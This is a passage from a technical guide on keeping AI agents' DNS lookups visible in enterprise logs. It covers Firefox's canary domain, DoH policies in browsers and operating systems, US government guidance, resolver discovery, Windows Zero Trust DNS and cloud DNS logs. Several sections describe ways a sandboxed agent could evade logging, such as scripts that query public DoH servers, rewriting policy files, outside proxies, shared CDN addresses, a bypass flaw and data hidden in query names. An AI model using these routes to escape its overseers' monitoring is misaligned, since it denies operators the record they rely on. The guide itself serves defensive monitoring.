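The calculation excludes probes that got no reply. For example, with invented numbers, if 900 probes received an address, 40 received NXDOMAIN and 60 timed out, the NXDOMAIN share would be 100 × 40 / 940, or about 4.3%.

Hardaker published the result as a graph of the daily percentage, without a summary number. The graph shows how often a probe's resolver returned NXDOMAIN. Firefox also accepts an empty answer or SERVFAIL as a signal, but resolvers that signal in those ways would not have been counted. Hardaker also had not checked which probes shared an internet provider, so one provider's decision could have been counted several times.

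The percentage also can't establish whether providers were abusing the canary. Pi-hole, a free DNS filter that people run at home, had added support for the signal by November 2019. A probe behind a Pi-hole and a probe whose provider blocked the name would both have received NXDOMAIN, and the volunteers who host RIPE Atlas probes are probably more likely than most people to use such filters. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would have to bypass any filter in the home and query the provider's resolver directly. Mozilla's own studies, which counted Firefox users, found what Grover called "non-trivial amounts of adoption", but he gave no figure.

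### Firefox's other checks

The canary is one of several tests Firefox runs before turning DoH on by default. Mozilla's *Security/DNS Over HTTPS/Heuristics* lists the rest, and any one of them is enough to keep DoH off.

- **Managed policies.** If an administrator has set any Firefox policy, even one unrelated to DNS, DoH stays off unless the DNSOverHTTPS policy turns it on.
- **Company certificates.** A browser decides which websites to trust with the help of a built-in set of root certificates. Companies add their own when they run a decrypting proxy, for example. Firefox takes an added root certificate, or a setting that makes it accept the ones installed on the machine, as a sign of a managed network.
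- **VPN, proxy or special DNS rules.** On Windows, Firefox looks for a VPN, a proxy or an entry in the Name Resolution Policy Table, where administrators can specify how Windows should look up names in particular domains.
- **Parental controls.** Firefox asks the operating system whether the user's account has them.
- **Forced safe search.** Some networks make Google and YouTube hide adult results by answering lookups of the ordinary site with the address of its filtered version. Firefox looks up both names and compares the addresses. If any of them match, it concludes that the network is filtering.
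- **Zscaler's canary.** The security company Zscaler had not adopted Mozilla's canary, so Firefox checks a separate name, sitereview.zscaler.com.

An ordinary company laptop will usually fail at least one of these tests and so keep using the company's resolver. But a sandbox built as a new Linux machine with an unmanaged copy of Firefox may have no policy, no added certificate and no parental controls. If an agent drives that browser in a region where DoH is on by default, the canary domain may be the only thing that keeps its lookups in the enterprise resolver's log.

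### The policies in 2026

An administrator who controls the machine can impose settings on it instead of just sending it a signal. Browsers and operating systems accept these settings, called policies, through Windows Group Policy, a device-management service or a file on the machine. The table is current as of late 2026. Its third column assumes the organisation manages the device but has not configured the setting in that row.

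| Setting | Values | Default on a managed device | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: DNSOverHTTPS | Enabled (true or false), with optional ProviderURL, ExcludedDomains, Fallback and Locked | No automatic DoH if any other Firefox policy is active | Yes, unless Locked is true |
| Chrome: DnsOverHttpsMode | off, automatic, secure | off | No |
| Edge: DnsOverHttpsMode | off, automatic, secure | Edge sends no DoH queries | No, once an administrator sets it |
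| Windows: DoH name resolution | Allow, Require, Prohibit | Local settings apply | Under Allow, through the local settings; not under Require or Prohibit |
| Apple: DNS settings | HTTPS or TLS, with a server and optional list of domains | No DNS setting from the organisation | Yes, unless the device is supervised and the profile forbids it |
| Apple: allowCloudPrivateRelay | true, false | Private Relay allowed | Not if set to false |

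According to Mozilla's *DNSOverHTTPS*, when the policy values Enabled and Fallback are both true, Firefox tries DoH first and uses the system's resolver if that fails. If Enabled is true but Fallback is false, a failed DoH lookup returns an error. If Enabled is false, DoH is off. Fallback defaults to true.

According to the documentation, lookups no longer go through the organisation's DNS servers unless the administrator supplies a ProviderURL, the web address of a DoH server. An organisation with its own DoH server can therefore encrypt lookups and still log them. It would enter that server as the ProviderURL, set Locked to true so that users can't change the settings, and list under ExcludedDomains any internal names that only the system's resolver can answer. An organisation without a DoH server would set Enabled to false and lock that setting.

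Chrome and Edge share a policy name and its three values: "off", "automatic" for opportunistic DoH, and "secure" for strict DoH. According to Microsoft's *Control the mode of DNS-over-HTTPS*, Edge may override the mode to look up the DoH server's own name. Edge can therefore leave an entry for that server in the enterprise resolver's log even in secure mode. Edge supports the policy on Windows, macOS and, from version 147, Android, but not on iOS.

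If an administrator leaves the policy unset on a managed device, Edge does not send DoH queries and may use the system's resolver instead. Chrome's default has the same effect. Google's *DNS over HTTPS same-provider auto-upgrade in Chrome* stated before the launch that in a managed environment with no DoH policy, Chrome would lock the setting to off and ignore any related command-line options. It would do the same where the operating system had parental controls.

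Leaving DoH off by default is convenient for logging, but some security advice recommends turning it on. Tenable's *4.7 Ensure 'Controls the mode of DNS-over-HTTPS' is set to 'Enabled'*, which reproduces a CIS benchmark, recommends setting Chrome's DoH mode to "secure". It also recommends setting the DnsOverHttpsTemplates policy, which specifies the DoH server Chrome uses. If that server belongs to a public service, Chrome's lookups no longer appear in the enterprise resolver's log.

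The managed-device rule can also turn DoH off unintentionally. In July 2026 a user of Fedora, a version of Linux, complained in *Fedora Chromium AI policy breaks DoH settings?* that Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, no longer allowed DoH. Fedora had shipped a policy file to disable an AI feature in the browser. Chromium treated that one file as a sign of a managed environment and locked DoH off. The user restored DoH by adding a second policy file that set the mode to "secure".

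"The user can't override it" describes the settings page. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine may be able to rewrite the policy itself, so a sandboxed agent with those rights could do what the Fedora user did. An operator who relies on a browser policy should prevent the agent from changing the policy files, or at least record changes to them.

The browser policies cover only the browser's own lookups, and Microsoft has a separate policy for the Windows stub resolver, which most other programs use. If that policy is set to Allow, the local settings for each network adapter decide whether Windows uses DoH. Require stops Windows from using a configured DNS server that doesn't support DoH, and removes the fallback to plain DNS. Prohibit stops any local DoH setting from taking effect. Tenable's *Ensure 'Configure DNS over HTTPS (DoH) name resolution' is set to 'Enabled'* repeats Microsoft's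 advice not to choose Require for computers that belong to a Windows domain, because they depend heavily on the DNS service in Windows Server, which, according to that advice, does not support DoH queries.

None of the three values sets the resolver by itself. Under Allow or Require, Windows encrypts queries to the DNS servers already configured, so lookups stay in the enterprise's log if the enterprise runs those servers. A browser with its own DoH client still needs a separate policy.

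On Apple devices, a device-management service can install a profile that sends lookups to a chosen server over DoH or DoT. The administrator can limit the profile to particular domains, and lookups of other names then go to the default DNS server. Apple's *DNSSettings* lists an older version of the profile for systems from iOS 14 and macOS 11 up to version 27.0. If a management service installs this version, it applies only to managed Wi-Fi networks. When a managed iPhone switches to its mobile connection, the setting stops applying and the phone's lookups no longer appear in the organisation's log.

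The replacement arrived in version 27 of Apple's systems. Apple's *NetworkDNSSettings* applies the settings to all networks on supervised devices, which an organisation usually owns and can control most fully. Devices with the lighter "device enrolment" still use the settings only on managed networks. The replacement profile also has an AllowFailover value, which Apple's sample configuration sets to false.

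Supervision also determines whether users can override the DNS settings. A parent who wanted to stop children from switching off a DNS profile tried the ProhibitDisablement flag, but it produced an error. NextDNS explained in *ProhibitDisablement flag in Apple configuration profile breaks the profile loading process* that the flag works only on supervised devices. On other devices, the user can set DNS back to Automatic.

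### Apple's signal for Private Relay

iCloud Private Relay is a privacy service for people who pay for Apple's iCloud+ storage. It sends traffic through two relays run by different organisations, so that neither can link a user to the sites the user visits. Apple's *Prepare your network or web server for iCloud Private Relay* lists what it covers: web browsing in Safari, DNS queries, and unencrypted web traffic from apps. On an unmanaged Mac with Private Relay switched on, the enterprise resolver may therefore have no record of what the user looked up, and the flow log contains connections to a relay.

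A network can block iCloud Private Relay by having its DNS resolver return either NXDOMAIN or a response with no error and no answer for mask.icloud.com and mask-h2.icloud.com. Apple warns against letting these lookups time out or silently dropping traffic to the relay, because either can cause delays.

Apple's signal resembles Mozilla's canary but is closer to a block, because Private Relay uses the two Apple names for its own traffic, whereas use-application-dns.net is needed only for the check. The device displays an alert, and the user has to either turn Private Relay off for that network or choose another one. Cisco confirms that users can't keep Private Relay running on a network that sends the signal, so the network's signal overrides the user's choice, the reverse of Firefox's rule. An organisation that manages its Macs or supervises its iPhones can set allowCloudPrivateRelay to false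 instead of using the signal.

Because of the alert, organisations that use the signal may have to explain why. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton does so in its *iCloud Private Relay*, telling staff and visitors that its own DNS servers have security settings that help protect the network.

### Software that never checks

A canary affects only software programmed to check for it. Mozilla intended its canary for "software such as Firefox", and Grover hoped that an IETF standard would lead more applications to check for one. Chrome never added a check, and the Chromium Projects' *DNS over HTTPS (aka DoH)* explains that there are no plans to support a canary because Chrome doesn't change the user's DNS provider.

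Most command-line tools use the operating system's stub resolver, but the exceptions are harder to control. The popular download tool curl has an option that sends its lookups to any DoH server the user names, and programming libraries let scripts do the same. Neither looks up use-application-dns.net first or reads a browser's policies.

An agent in a sandbox could write a short script that uses such a library to query a public DoH server. The script's lookups would bypass the enterprise resolver even if the operator had blocked the canary domain, locked DoH off in Firefox and set it to "off" in Chrome and Edge.

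## Bringing lookups back to a logged resolver from 2020

A network operator can stop a script like that without controlling the browser or the script, because the DoH queries still have to leave through the operator's network. Between 2020 and 2026, US government bodies published four documents on how to do this. The earliest told agencies to turn off encrypted DNS in browsers for the time being. The later ones recommended running encrypted DNS in-house and blocking outside encrypted DNS services.

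### From switching it off to running it

In April 2020, two months after Firefox began turning on DoH for American users, CISA director Christopher Krebs wrote to the chief information officers of US civilian agencies. His memo, *Addressing Domain Name System Resolution on Federal Networks* (Krebs, 2020), reminded them that the law required them to use a government filtering service called EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated (E3A). When an agency looked up a domain known to be harmful, E3A returned a safe address instead of the real one. It also let CISA see which domains agencies were looking up. But E3A did not support encrypted DNS, and a browser that sent its queries to an outside DoH service would bypass it.

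Krebs required only that agencies' resolvers use E3A as their main upstream resolver, the server to which they pass queries they can't answer themselves. He recommended that agencies also drop traffic on port 53 except to and from authorised DNS servers, drop DoT traffic on port 853 unless their work depended on it, and disable DoH in browsers until CISA had an encrypted service to offer. In a footnote, he still allowed agencies to run encrypted resolvers inside their own networks. In another, he noted that E3A couldn't send Mozilla's canary signal because it could only redirect a name, not return NXDOMAIN.

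Nine months later, the US National Security Agency's *Adopting Encrypted DNS in Enterprise Environments* (2021) recommended that enterprises in general choose one resolver, their own or an outside provider's, and preferably encrypt the queries sent to it. It also recommended blocking all other encrypted resolvers. If the chosen resolver doesn't support encryption, the agency prefers disabling encrypted DNS altogether, because it considers losing security controls worse than losing privacy on the local network. It doesn't object to outside DoH services for people at home or travelling without enterprise DNS controls.

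In January 2022 the White House budget office made encryption a requirement for civilian agencies, wherever their technology supported it. CISA's *Encrypted DNS Implementation Guidance* (2024) explains how to comply. By then CISA had replaced E3A's DNS filter with a service called Protective DNS, which accepts DoH and DoT. The guidance suggests six phases:

1. Use Protective DNS as the upstream resolver.
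2. Block unauthorised DNS traffic, and configure machines to use only the agency's resolvers.
3. Encrypt queries from the agency's resolvers to Protective DNS.
4. Encrypt queries from laptops and phones that leave the building.
5. Encrypt queries from cloud systems.
6. Encrypt queries from machines on the agency's own premises.

Phase 2 does the most for an agency's log because it stops queries from bypassing the resolver. Phase 6 protects queries that the resolver would have received anyway. CISA seems to have put Phase 6 last partly because much of the equipment wasn't ready. Microsoft's DNS server, for example, could not encrypt queries in either direction, and CISA suggested putting proxies in front of servers with such limits. Neowin's *Windows Server gets DNS over HTTPS (DoH) support* reports that Microsoft has since made DoH generally available in Windows DNS Server, so older advice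 for Windows domains that assumed this was impossible is out of date on that point.

Rose and colleagues gave similar advice to organisations of all kinds in March 2026. They recommend encrypting internal and external DNS traffic wherever feasible and, like CISA, using firewalls to block unauthorised DoT and DoQ.

| Document | Audience | Encrypted DNS to the organisation's resolver | Other resolvers |
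|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs, April 2020 | US civilian agencies | Allowed, but browser DoH should stay off for now | Drop outside traffic on ports 53 and 853, with exceptions |
| NSA, January 2021 | Enterprises | Recommended if the resolver supports it | Block outside plain DNS, DoT and known DoH servers |
| CISA, April 2024 | US civilian agencies | Required where technically supported | Block ports 53 and 853 and well-known DoH providers, and consider methods that don't depend on a list |
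| Rose and colleagues, March 2026 | Any organisation | Recommended wherever feasible | Block ports 53 and 853, the names of known DoH servers, and DoH services with dedicated addresses |

The four documents differ on encryption, but all recommend sending lookups through a resolver the organisation has chosen. They also differ, more subtly, on what should happen when encryption fails. NSA expects that a client whose DoH server is blocked will usually fall back to plain DNS and so to the enterprise resolver, where the lookup can be logged. CISA tells agencies to disable that fallback on their own machines, because an attacker could trigger it too. An operator can reasonably do both, by setting managed programs to use only the enterprise's DoH server and relying on fallback for programs it doesn't manage.

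CISA and Krebs also allow an agency's resolver to use a public resolver while the government service is unavailable. CISA wants an alert when this happens, because the filter no longer applies. The agency's own log is unaffected, since its machines still query the same resolver.

### How a network offers its own encrypted resolver

For years, a machine joining a network received only an IP address for its resolver, usually through DHCP. That is enough for plain DNS, but to encrypt its queries, a client may also need the server's name, the protocols it supports, a port number and, for DoH, a URL path. Two standards from November 2023 let a client obtain these details automatically.

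*Discovery of Designated Resolvers* (Pauly, Kinnear and colleagues, 2023) describes the DDR exchange, which starts from the resolver address the client already has. For example, DHCP may have given a machine the address 198.51.100.53.

1. The stub resolver sends 198.51.100.53 a plain DNS query for the special name _dns.resolver.arpa, asking for an SVCB (service binding) record. It should do this before it makes any other query.
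2. The resolver replies with details of its own encrypted service. The record might give the server name doh.example.net, indicate DoH, and specify the path /dns-query. The resolver should include the server's IP address too, which saves the client another lookup.
3. The client opens a TLS connection to doh.example.net and checks its certificate. The certificate must lead back to an authority that the client trusts, and it must list 198.51.100.53, the address the client started from.
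4. If both checks pass, the client should send its later queries to doh.example.net. If either fails, it must not switch automatically.

The address check is needed because the exchange begins unencrypted. An attacker on the network could forge the reply in step 2 to name their own DoH server, with a valid certificate for that server's name, but they should not be able to get a certificate that lists 198.51.100.53.

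Private addresses are a problem for this check. Many networks have a machine at 10.0.0.53, so a certificate authority normally cannot safely confirm who controls that address. Pauly and colleagues therefore allow a client to encrypt without verifying the resolver's identity if the encrypted service has the same IP address as the unencrypted one. An enterprise whose resolver is at 10.0.0.53 could add DoT at that address, but clients should not automatically switch to an unverified server at 10.0.0.54.

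Forwarders also complicate DDR. If a forwarder passes the special query to the resolver behind it, the client receives details of a server whose certificate probably doesn't list the forwarder's address, so the check fails. Under the standard, forwarders should not normally pass these queries on. If an operator wants sandboxes to encrypt their queries to a local forwarder, they have to set up encryption on the forwarder itself. This also keeps the sandboxes' addresses in the forwarder's log.

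Discovery of Network-designated Resolvers (DNR) avoids the special query. Boucadair, Reddy.K and colleagues (2023), in *DHCP and Router Advertisement Options for the Discovery of Network-designated Resolvers (DNR)*, put the details in the messages that configure the machine:

1. The client requests the encrypted DNS option when it asks the DHCP server for its settings.
2. The DHCP server replies with the encrypted resolver's name and normally its IP addresses, protocols, ports and any DoH path. On IPv6 networks, a router can announce the same information.
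3. The client connects to one of those addresses and checks that the resolver's certificate matches the name.

DNR suits a company whose resolver has a private address, because the client checks the resolver's name instead of its address. The company can get an ordinary certificate for dns.example.com and announce that name with the address 10.0.0.53. If a client learns of different encrypted resolvers through DNR and DDR, DNR takes precedence.

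Neither standard requires a client to use the resolver it finds. Under DDR, a client may follow its own policy or the user's choice. Boucadair and colleagues recommend that a client prefer the network's encrypted resolver to its plain one, but their standard doesn't cover the choice between that resolver and one from elsewhere. Leaving that choice open is sensible because the certificate check proves only that the client has reached the server the network named. In a café, an attacker who can forge DHCP messages can name their own resolver and pass the check.

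An attacker can also drop the DDR query or its answer, leaving the client unable to tell whether the resolver has an encrypted service. Software with a hard-coded DoH server may never send the query. Discovery therefore helps an operator with cooperative software, by removing one reason to use another resolver for encryption, but it does nothing about the agent's script.

### Closing the other routes

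Suppose the script sends its queries to a public DoH server, dnsserver.example.net, at 203.0.113.7. The operator can choose from four controls, and those that depend less on recognising the script's traffic are stronger.

**Device policy.** The browser and operating-system policies described earlier can keep managed software on the enterprise resolver. CISA advises agencies to prevent changes to these settings or reverse them automatically, and to check each software update for new DNS features. These policies don't affect the script because it doesn't read them. A policy that stops the agent from installing or running unapproved programs might affect it, but a coding agent usually needs to run code it has just written.

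**Blocking ports 53 and 853.** A firewall can let only the enterprise resolver send outside traffic to these ports, over both TCP and UDP. This blocks plain DNS, DoT and DoQ to outside resolvers on their standard ports, and needs no list of servers. It also blocks lookups that malware redirects by changing a machine's resolver setting, a technique Rose and colleagues describe. But a client and server can agree on another port, and one of Pauly and colleagues' example records lists a DoT service on port 8530. The rule also doesn't stop the script's DoH traffic, which uses port 443. The operator can't close that port without blocking most of the web.

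**Refusing known DoH servers.** The enterprise resolver can refuse to give out the address of dnsserver.example.net. Rose and colleagues suggest doing this with a response policy zone (RPZ), a list of names for which a resolver changes its normal answer. If the script first looks up its DoH server through the operating system, the lookup fails and the log records the attempt. If the script already contains the address 203.0.113.7, it skips that lookup, and a firewall rule has to block the address.

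Such lists are always incomplete. A scan by García and colleagues found 899 working resolvers that were missing from the combined public lists. An agent that can rent or control an outside machine could also set up a new resolver in a few minutes.

A longer list of blocked addresses also blocks more legitimate traffic. Suppose the DoH server uses the same content delivery network as packages.example.com, and both have the address 192.0.2.10. Blocking that address stops the script's lookups, but it also stops package installation and access to every other site at that address. Rose and colleagues therefore recommend firewall rules only for DoH services with dedicated addresses. The name-based block would leave the other sites reachable, but a script that already had the DoH server's address could bypass it.

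A decrypting proxy can find DoH without a list of DoH resolvers, because it can read the web request and see the DNS message inside. NSA warns that the inspection equipment must be able to interpret DoH requests, since the decrypted query doesn't arrive on port 53, where older tools expect it. CISA also suggests this method. However, it requires the operator to decrypt the agent's web traffic, and DNS logs were attractive because they avoided that.

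**Refusing everything except approved destinations.** The operator can block all egress by default and permit only listed hosts. The script then can't reach the public DoH server, which isn't listed, even if nobody has identified it as a DoH server. The list is hard to write because operators think of destinations as names, while a basic firewall works with addresses. The addresses behind a name may change during the day, so a list that is correct in the morning may block the package registry by the afternoon.

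### Letting the lookup open the firewall

An operator can handle changing addresses by having each DNS answer update the firewall. The firewall starts by blocking nearly all of a machine's outbound traffic. When the approved resolver returns an address, the firewall allows connections to it for a limited time. A program that skips the lookup or uses a different resolver can't connect.

The firewall applies its conditions before allowing a connection, so any connection without a matching lookup fails unless an administrator has made an exception for the address. An investigator who matches lookups to flows applies much the same conditions afterwards.

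Microsoft's version for Windows is called Zero Trust DNS, after the security approach in which nothing gets access merely because it is inside the network. Tommy Jensen, who helped write both discovery standards, announced it in May 2024. Jensen's post, *Announcing Zero Trust DNS Private Preview* (tojens, 2024), presented it as a way out of an "arms race" to identify and block encrypted DNS. During a later public preview, Microsoft told customers not to use it in production.

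*Zero Trust DNS is Here* (Patange, 2025) announced the feature's general availability on 18 November 2025 for the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11. The Home and Pro editions don't have it. It is off by default, and an administrator turns it on at the command line or with a configuration file.

Microsoft's *Zero Trust DNS* describes how Windows blocks all outbound traffic except connections to the configured DNS servers, the messages a machine needs to join a network, and any address ranges the administrator has exempted. The configured servers must support DoH or DoT, and Windows ignores any other resolvers the local network offers. When a configured server answers a query from the Windows DNS client, Windows permits traffic to the addresses in the answer before passing the answer to the program, because a fast program could otherwise try to connect before the firewall was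 ready.

How long the permission lasts depends on the configuration. The sample file in *Deploying Zero Trust DNS* sets a maximum of 86,400 seconds, or one day. Suppose an agent runs on a Windows 11 Enterprise machine where permissions last the full day, and the trusted resolver resolves any name that isn't on its list of malicious domains.

| Time | What the agent's programs do | Result | Resolver log |
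|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | The installer looks up packages.example.com, receives 192.0.2.10 and connects | Allowed | The name and the address |
| 14:05 | The script tries to query the DoH server at 203.0.113.7 | Blocked | Nothing |
| 14:06 | Another program tries the fixed address 203.0.113.80 | Blocked | Nothing |
| 14:07 | That program looks up files.example.org through Windows, receives 203.0.113.80 and connects | Allowed | The name and the address |
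| 14:30 | The script connects to 192.0.2.10 without a lookup and requests docs.example.org, which shares that address | Allowed | Only the earlier lookup of packages.example.com |

The connection at 14:07 reaches the same machine that the program failed to reach a minute earlier. Windows blocked the earlier attempt because of the missing lookup, not because of the destination. An operator who mainly wants a record can therefore let the trusted resolver answer nearly every query. The agent can then browse freely, but it still has to put a name in the log before it can reach a new address. An operator who also wants to restrict the agent can have the resolver answer only for approved names.

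Windows also logs the attempted connections, including the three that left no new entry in the resolver's log. The two logs are most useful together, because the agent can't reach the resolver's. An administrator can also give each machine a certificate that identifies it to the resolver even when its IP address changes. If the resolver logs that identity, an investigator wouldn't have to work out which machine had which address.

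The example also shows why an investigator has to know the settings. The 192.0.2.10 answer had a TTL of 300 seconds, so matching connections only to unexpired answers would leave the 14:30 connection unexplained. Windows permitted it because the one-day limit had not run out. A shorter limit would keep logged lookups closer in time to the connections that rely on them, but could interrupt programs that reuse addresses for longer than they should.

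### What stops working

A firewall that requires a lookup also blocks a lot of legitimate traffic. Microsoft lists video calls that exchange addresses without using DNS, printers and wireless displays that announce themselves on the local network, and the sign-in pages of hotel Wi-Fi. The firewall also stops Windows computers from passing updates to each other, and this sharing was one of the most common explanations for nameless addresses in Tharayil and colleagues' study. Browsers with their own DoH client stop working too, because they either can't reach their DoH server or receive addresses that Windows won't let them use.

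Microsoft therefore recommends starting in audit mode, in which Windows records the connections it would have blocked but lets them through. The administrator can then exempt the addresses that important programs need. *Deploying Zero Trust DNS* calls for exemptions for Microsoft 365 services, including Teams. Programs can reach any host in an exempted range without leaving a lookup in the resolver's log. heise online's *Zero trust at Microsoft* raises the concern that administrators could exempt so much that the feature becomes a placebo.

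That worry applies more to office laptops than to agents. An agent that fixes code has no use for a wireless display or hotel Wi-Fi, and it needs few exemptions if it can reach its model and package registries by name. The operator can also block traffic to addresses that come from the machine's hosts file, so an agent can't bypass the resolver by editing that file.

### The gaps that remain

The last row of the example shows the effect of shared addresses. Once Windows has permitted 192.0.2.10 for one site, a program can use that address to reach any other site hosted there, and that site's name need not appear in the resolver log. If an outside DoH server shares the address, the program can query that server too. It can connect to the addresses it learns this way only if Windows has already permitted them for another reason, which may often be the case on a large delivery network.

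An approved service may also relay traffic. When a machine connects to a VPN, Windows associates everything in the tunnel with the name of the VPN's gateway, whatever the final destination. Microsoft advises administrators to check names at the far end of the tunnel. At an online event about Microsoft's *Zero Trust DNS*, Patange confirmed that proxies can carry traffic to allowed destinations if the trusted resolver supplied the gateway's address. This is useful for a company's own proxy, but an agent that can reach an outside proxy by name can use it to contact other hosts. An agent could use a website that fetches pages on request in the same way. In each case the resolver log contains the relay's name, and only the relay's log could show where the traffic went.

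Software with its own network stack (the part that handles network traffic) can bypass the Windows firewall. Microsoft's example from the preview is Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows, and heise online reports the same of virtual machines. A coding agent may well work in one of these. An operator should test whether the block covers the environment where the agent's commands run and, if it doesn't, enforce the rule outside that environment.

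Anyone with administrator rights can switch Zero Trust DNS off or add exemptions. Microsoft doesn't support it on machines whose regular users have those rights, and an agent should not have them either. Even without them, an agent could have exploited a flaw that Microsoft fixed on 14 July 2026. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-50295 Windows Zero Trust DNS Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw medium severity and says a local attacker with low privileges could use it to bypass enforcement. Microsoft knew of no attacks using it. An agent's code normally runs locally with low privileges, so such flaws deserve quicker attention on an agent's machine than the rating suggests.

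Blocking connections also doesn't stop an agent from sending data out inside the names it looks up. Rose and colleagues recommend watching for unusually many queries from one machine, changes in its query pattern, random-looking names and known malicious domains. Forcing lookups through the enterprise resolver does help here, because its log contains the names that carried the data.

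## Where AI agents' lookups are made and logged

The enterprise resolver can log only the lookups that reach it, and an AI agent's lookups can start in several places. In one task, an agent may run a command in a container, send a request through a proxy, use a browser, and have its model's provider fetch a web page. A different machine may do the DNS lookup for each of these.

### One task by four routes

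Suppose a company runs an agent in a container at 10.20.0.15 that sends its DNS queries directly to the enterprise resolver. A user asks the agent to upgrade a Python library and fix whatever breaks. The "example" names in the table are invented, and the others are real.

| What the agent does | Machine that looks up the host | Log with the host's name | Entries under 10.20.0.15 in the enterprise resolver's log |
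|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the library with a shell command | The container | The enterprise resolver's | pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org |
| Downloads test data from data.example.net through the company's HTTP proxy | The proxy | The proxy's own, and that of the resolver the proxy uses | At most the proxy's name |
| Opens docs.example.org in an automated browser | The container, through the operating system's stub resolver or the browser's own | The enterprise resolver's, or an outside DoH provider's | docs.example.org and the page's other hosts, or at most the DoH server's name |
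| Reads a page on blog.example.com with the model provider's fetch tool | The provider's server, unless it has a stored copy | The provider's, if it keeps one | At most the provider's name, such as api.anthropic.com |

The shell command leaves the fullest record. It connects to pypi.org, which lists the available versions of a library, and to files.pythonhosted.org, which stores the files, though the harness may log only the command. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers the hosted version of the coding agent Codex, lists pypi.org and pythonhosted.org separately among about 70 domains that customers can allow with one setting.

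A program that ignores the HTTP proxy setting may make its own lookup and then fail to connect. This seems to have happened to a user in *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The user's test program failed with a network-unreachable error that included the host's IP address, so the program had probably already looked up the name. Another user replied that requests had to go through the proxy setting. Proxies that use the SOCKS5 protocol accept either a name or an address, so the program's settings may determine which machine makes the lookup.

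The browser is the hardest of the four to predict. By default, Chrome keeps the machine's existing DNS provider, while Firefox may send lookups to Cloudflare in some countries. Automation software can start either browser with different settings, so an operator should test the one the agent uses. One test is to have the browser open a previously unused name under a domain the company controls, such as check-4821.example.com. If the page loads but the enterprise resolver's log has no entry for the name, the lookup went elsewhere. The name has to exist in public DNS because Firefox can fall back to the system's resolver when its DoH provider returns NXDOMAIN, and the test would then appear to pass.

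### Tools that run at the model's provider

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool for the company's Claude models. When the model calls the tool to read a page, Anthropic's servers retrieve the page and return the text in their response to the customer's program. The customer's sandbox never connects to the website. The sandbox's resolver log may contain api.anthropic.com, but the agent has to contact that host anyway to use the model, so the entry doesn't show that a fetch took place.

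The response contains the page's full URL, the time of retrieval and the text. A DNS log could not hold as much, because it does not include the URL's path. But the response goes to the harness, so an investigator who doubts the harness's log would have to ask Anthropic for a separate record, if Anthropic keeps one. The tool may also return a stored copy, so the website might not have received a request at that time.

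According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages unless the user turns on live search or gives the agent full access to the machine. An agent can therefore read a page's contents without any machine looking up the site during the task. OpenAI restricts its own use of Codex to the index.

Anthropic also limits the fetch tool to URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result, so the model can't compose a new URL with stolen data in it. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and suggests that customers restrict the tool to known domains or turn it off where leaks are a concern.

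Sometimes the provider hosts the whole sandbox. The hosted version of Codex runs each task in a container that OpenAI manages. Setup scripts run first with full internet access, and then the agent runs with access off by default. A customer can turn it on for listed domains and can also block the kinds of web request that normally upload data. Lookups in either phase start on OpenAI's machines, so the customer's resolver has no record of them. A customer that wants its own resolver log has to run the agent on a network it controls.

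### What the cloud logs contain

Companies often run agents on rented cloud machines, where the cloud provider also supplies the resolver. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added logging to its resolver in August 2020. Before that, customers who wanted a log had to run their own DNS servers, according to AWS's *Amazon Route 53 Resolver Now Supports VPC DNS Query Logging* (2020). The log covers lookups made within a virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's private network inside AWS, including those from short-lived functions and container clusters.

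Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure offer similar logs. Many clusters that run containers with Kubernetes use CoreDNS as their DNS server. All four logs below contain the queried name, record type and response code.

| Log | What identifies the workload | Answer included? | Queries answered from the resolver's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS VPC Resolver | VPC, source address, instance ID | Yes | Omitted |
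| Google Cloud DNS | Network and source address, plus name and ID for Compute Engine virtual machines | Yes, up to 260 bytes | Unclear |
| Azure DNS | Virtual network, source address | Yes | Unclear |
| CoreDNS, default format | Source address | No | Included |

The AWS log's most important limitation is that it omits queries answered from the resolver's cache. AWS's *Resolver query logging* (2025) gives the example of a machine that looks up accounting.example.com twice. The resolver logs the first query and caches the answer. If the second query comes from the same network interface before the answer expires, the resolver answers from its cache and logs nothing. Two sandboxes that share an interface could therefore look up the same name a minute apart and leave only one log entry. Caches inside the sandbox already reduce the number of logged queries, and the resolver's cache reduces it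 further.

AWS's *Values that appear in VPC Resolver query logs* warns that customers may see instance IDs that don't exist in their own account, because those queries came from one of AWS's managed services for functions or containers. Agents often run on such services, so the operator may have to rely on the source address instead. AWS also advises customers with high query rates to send the log to its storage service, S3, to avoid throttling.

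Google Cloud's *Use logging and monitoring* estimates about 5 MB of log data for every 10,000 queries, or 500 bytes each. At that size, the imaginary fleet of 1,000 agents would produce 2.5 GB a day instead of 1 GB. Google truncates answers in its logs at 260 bytes, so the log of a long answer may omit the address the program went on to use.

The page doesn't specify whether the log includes queries that Google's resolver answers from its cache. iCompaas, a compliance company, tells its customers that Cloud DNS doesn't log queries answered from a cache, but this could refer to caches on the customers' own machines. An operator can find out by sending the same query twice and counting the log entries.

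Tenable's *2.12 Ensure That Cloud DNS Logging Is Enabled for All VPC Networks* reproduces a benchmark that recommends Google's DNS log because IP addresses change often in a cloud and are poor evidence on their own. To make the record complete, the benchmark also calls for blocking outbound traffic on UDP port 53 and, because of DoH, on TCP port 443. Taken literally, the block on port 443 would cut an agent off from its model and nearly every package registry. Blocking only known DoH servers is more practical, though lists of them are always incomplete.

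Microsoft's *DNSQueryLogs* lists the columns in Azure's log, which include the answer, the source address and port, and the virtual network, but no machine name or ID. According to Microsoft, the policy that controls logging and filtering applies to a whole virtual network at a time. An operator could put agents in their own virtual network, so that the network ID at least separates them from the company's other machines. The policy can allow, block or raise an alert on a lookup, and Azure logs all three outcomes.

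### Containers and the cluster's own DNS server

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, each of which normally has its own IP address. A pod usually sends its queries to the cluster's DNS server, often CoreDNS, which answers for names inside the cluster and forwards the rest to the cloud's resolver. The resolver's log then contains CoreDNS's address instead of the pod's, so an operator needs the CoreDNS log to find out which pod made a lookup.

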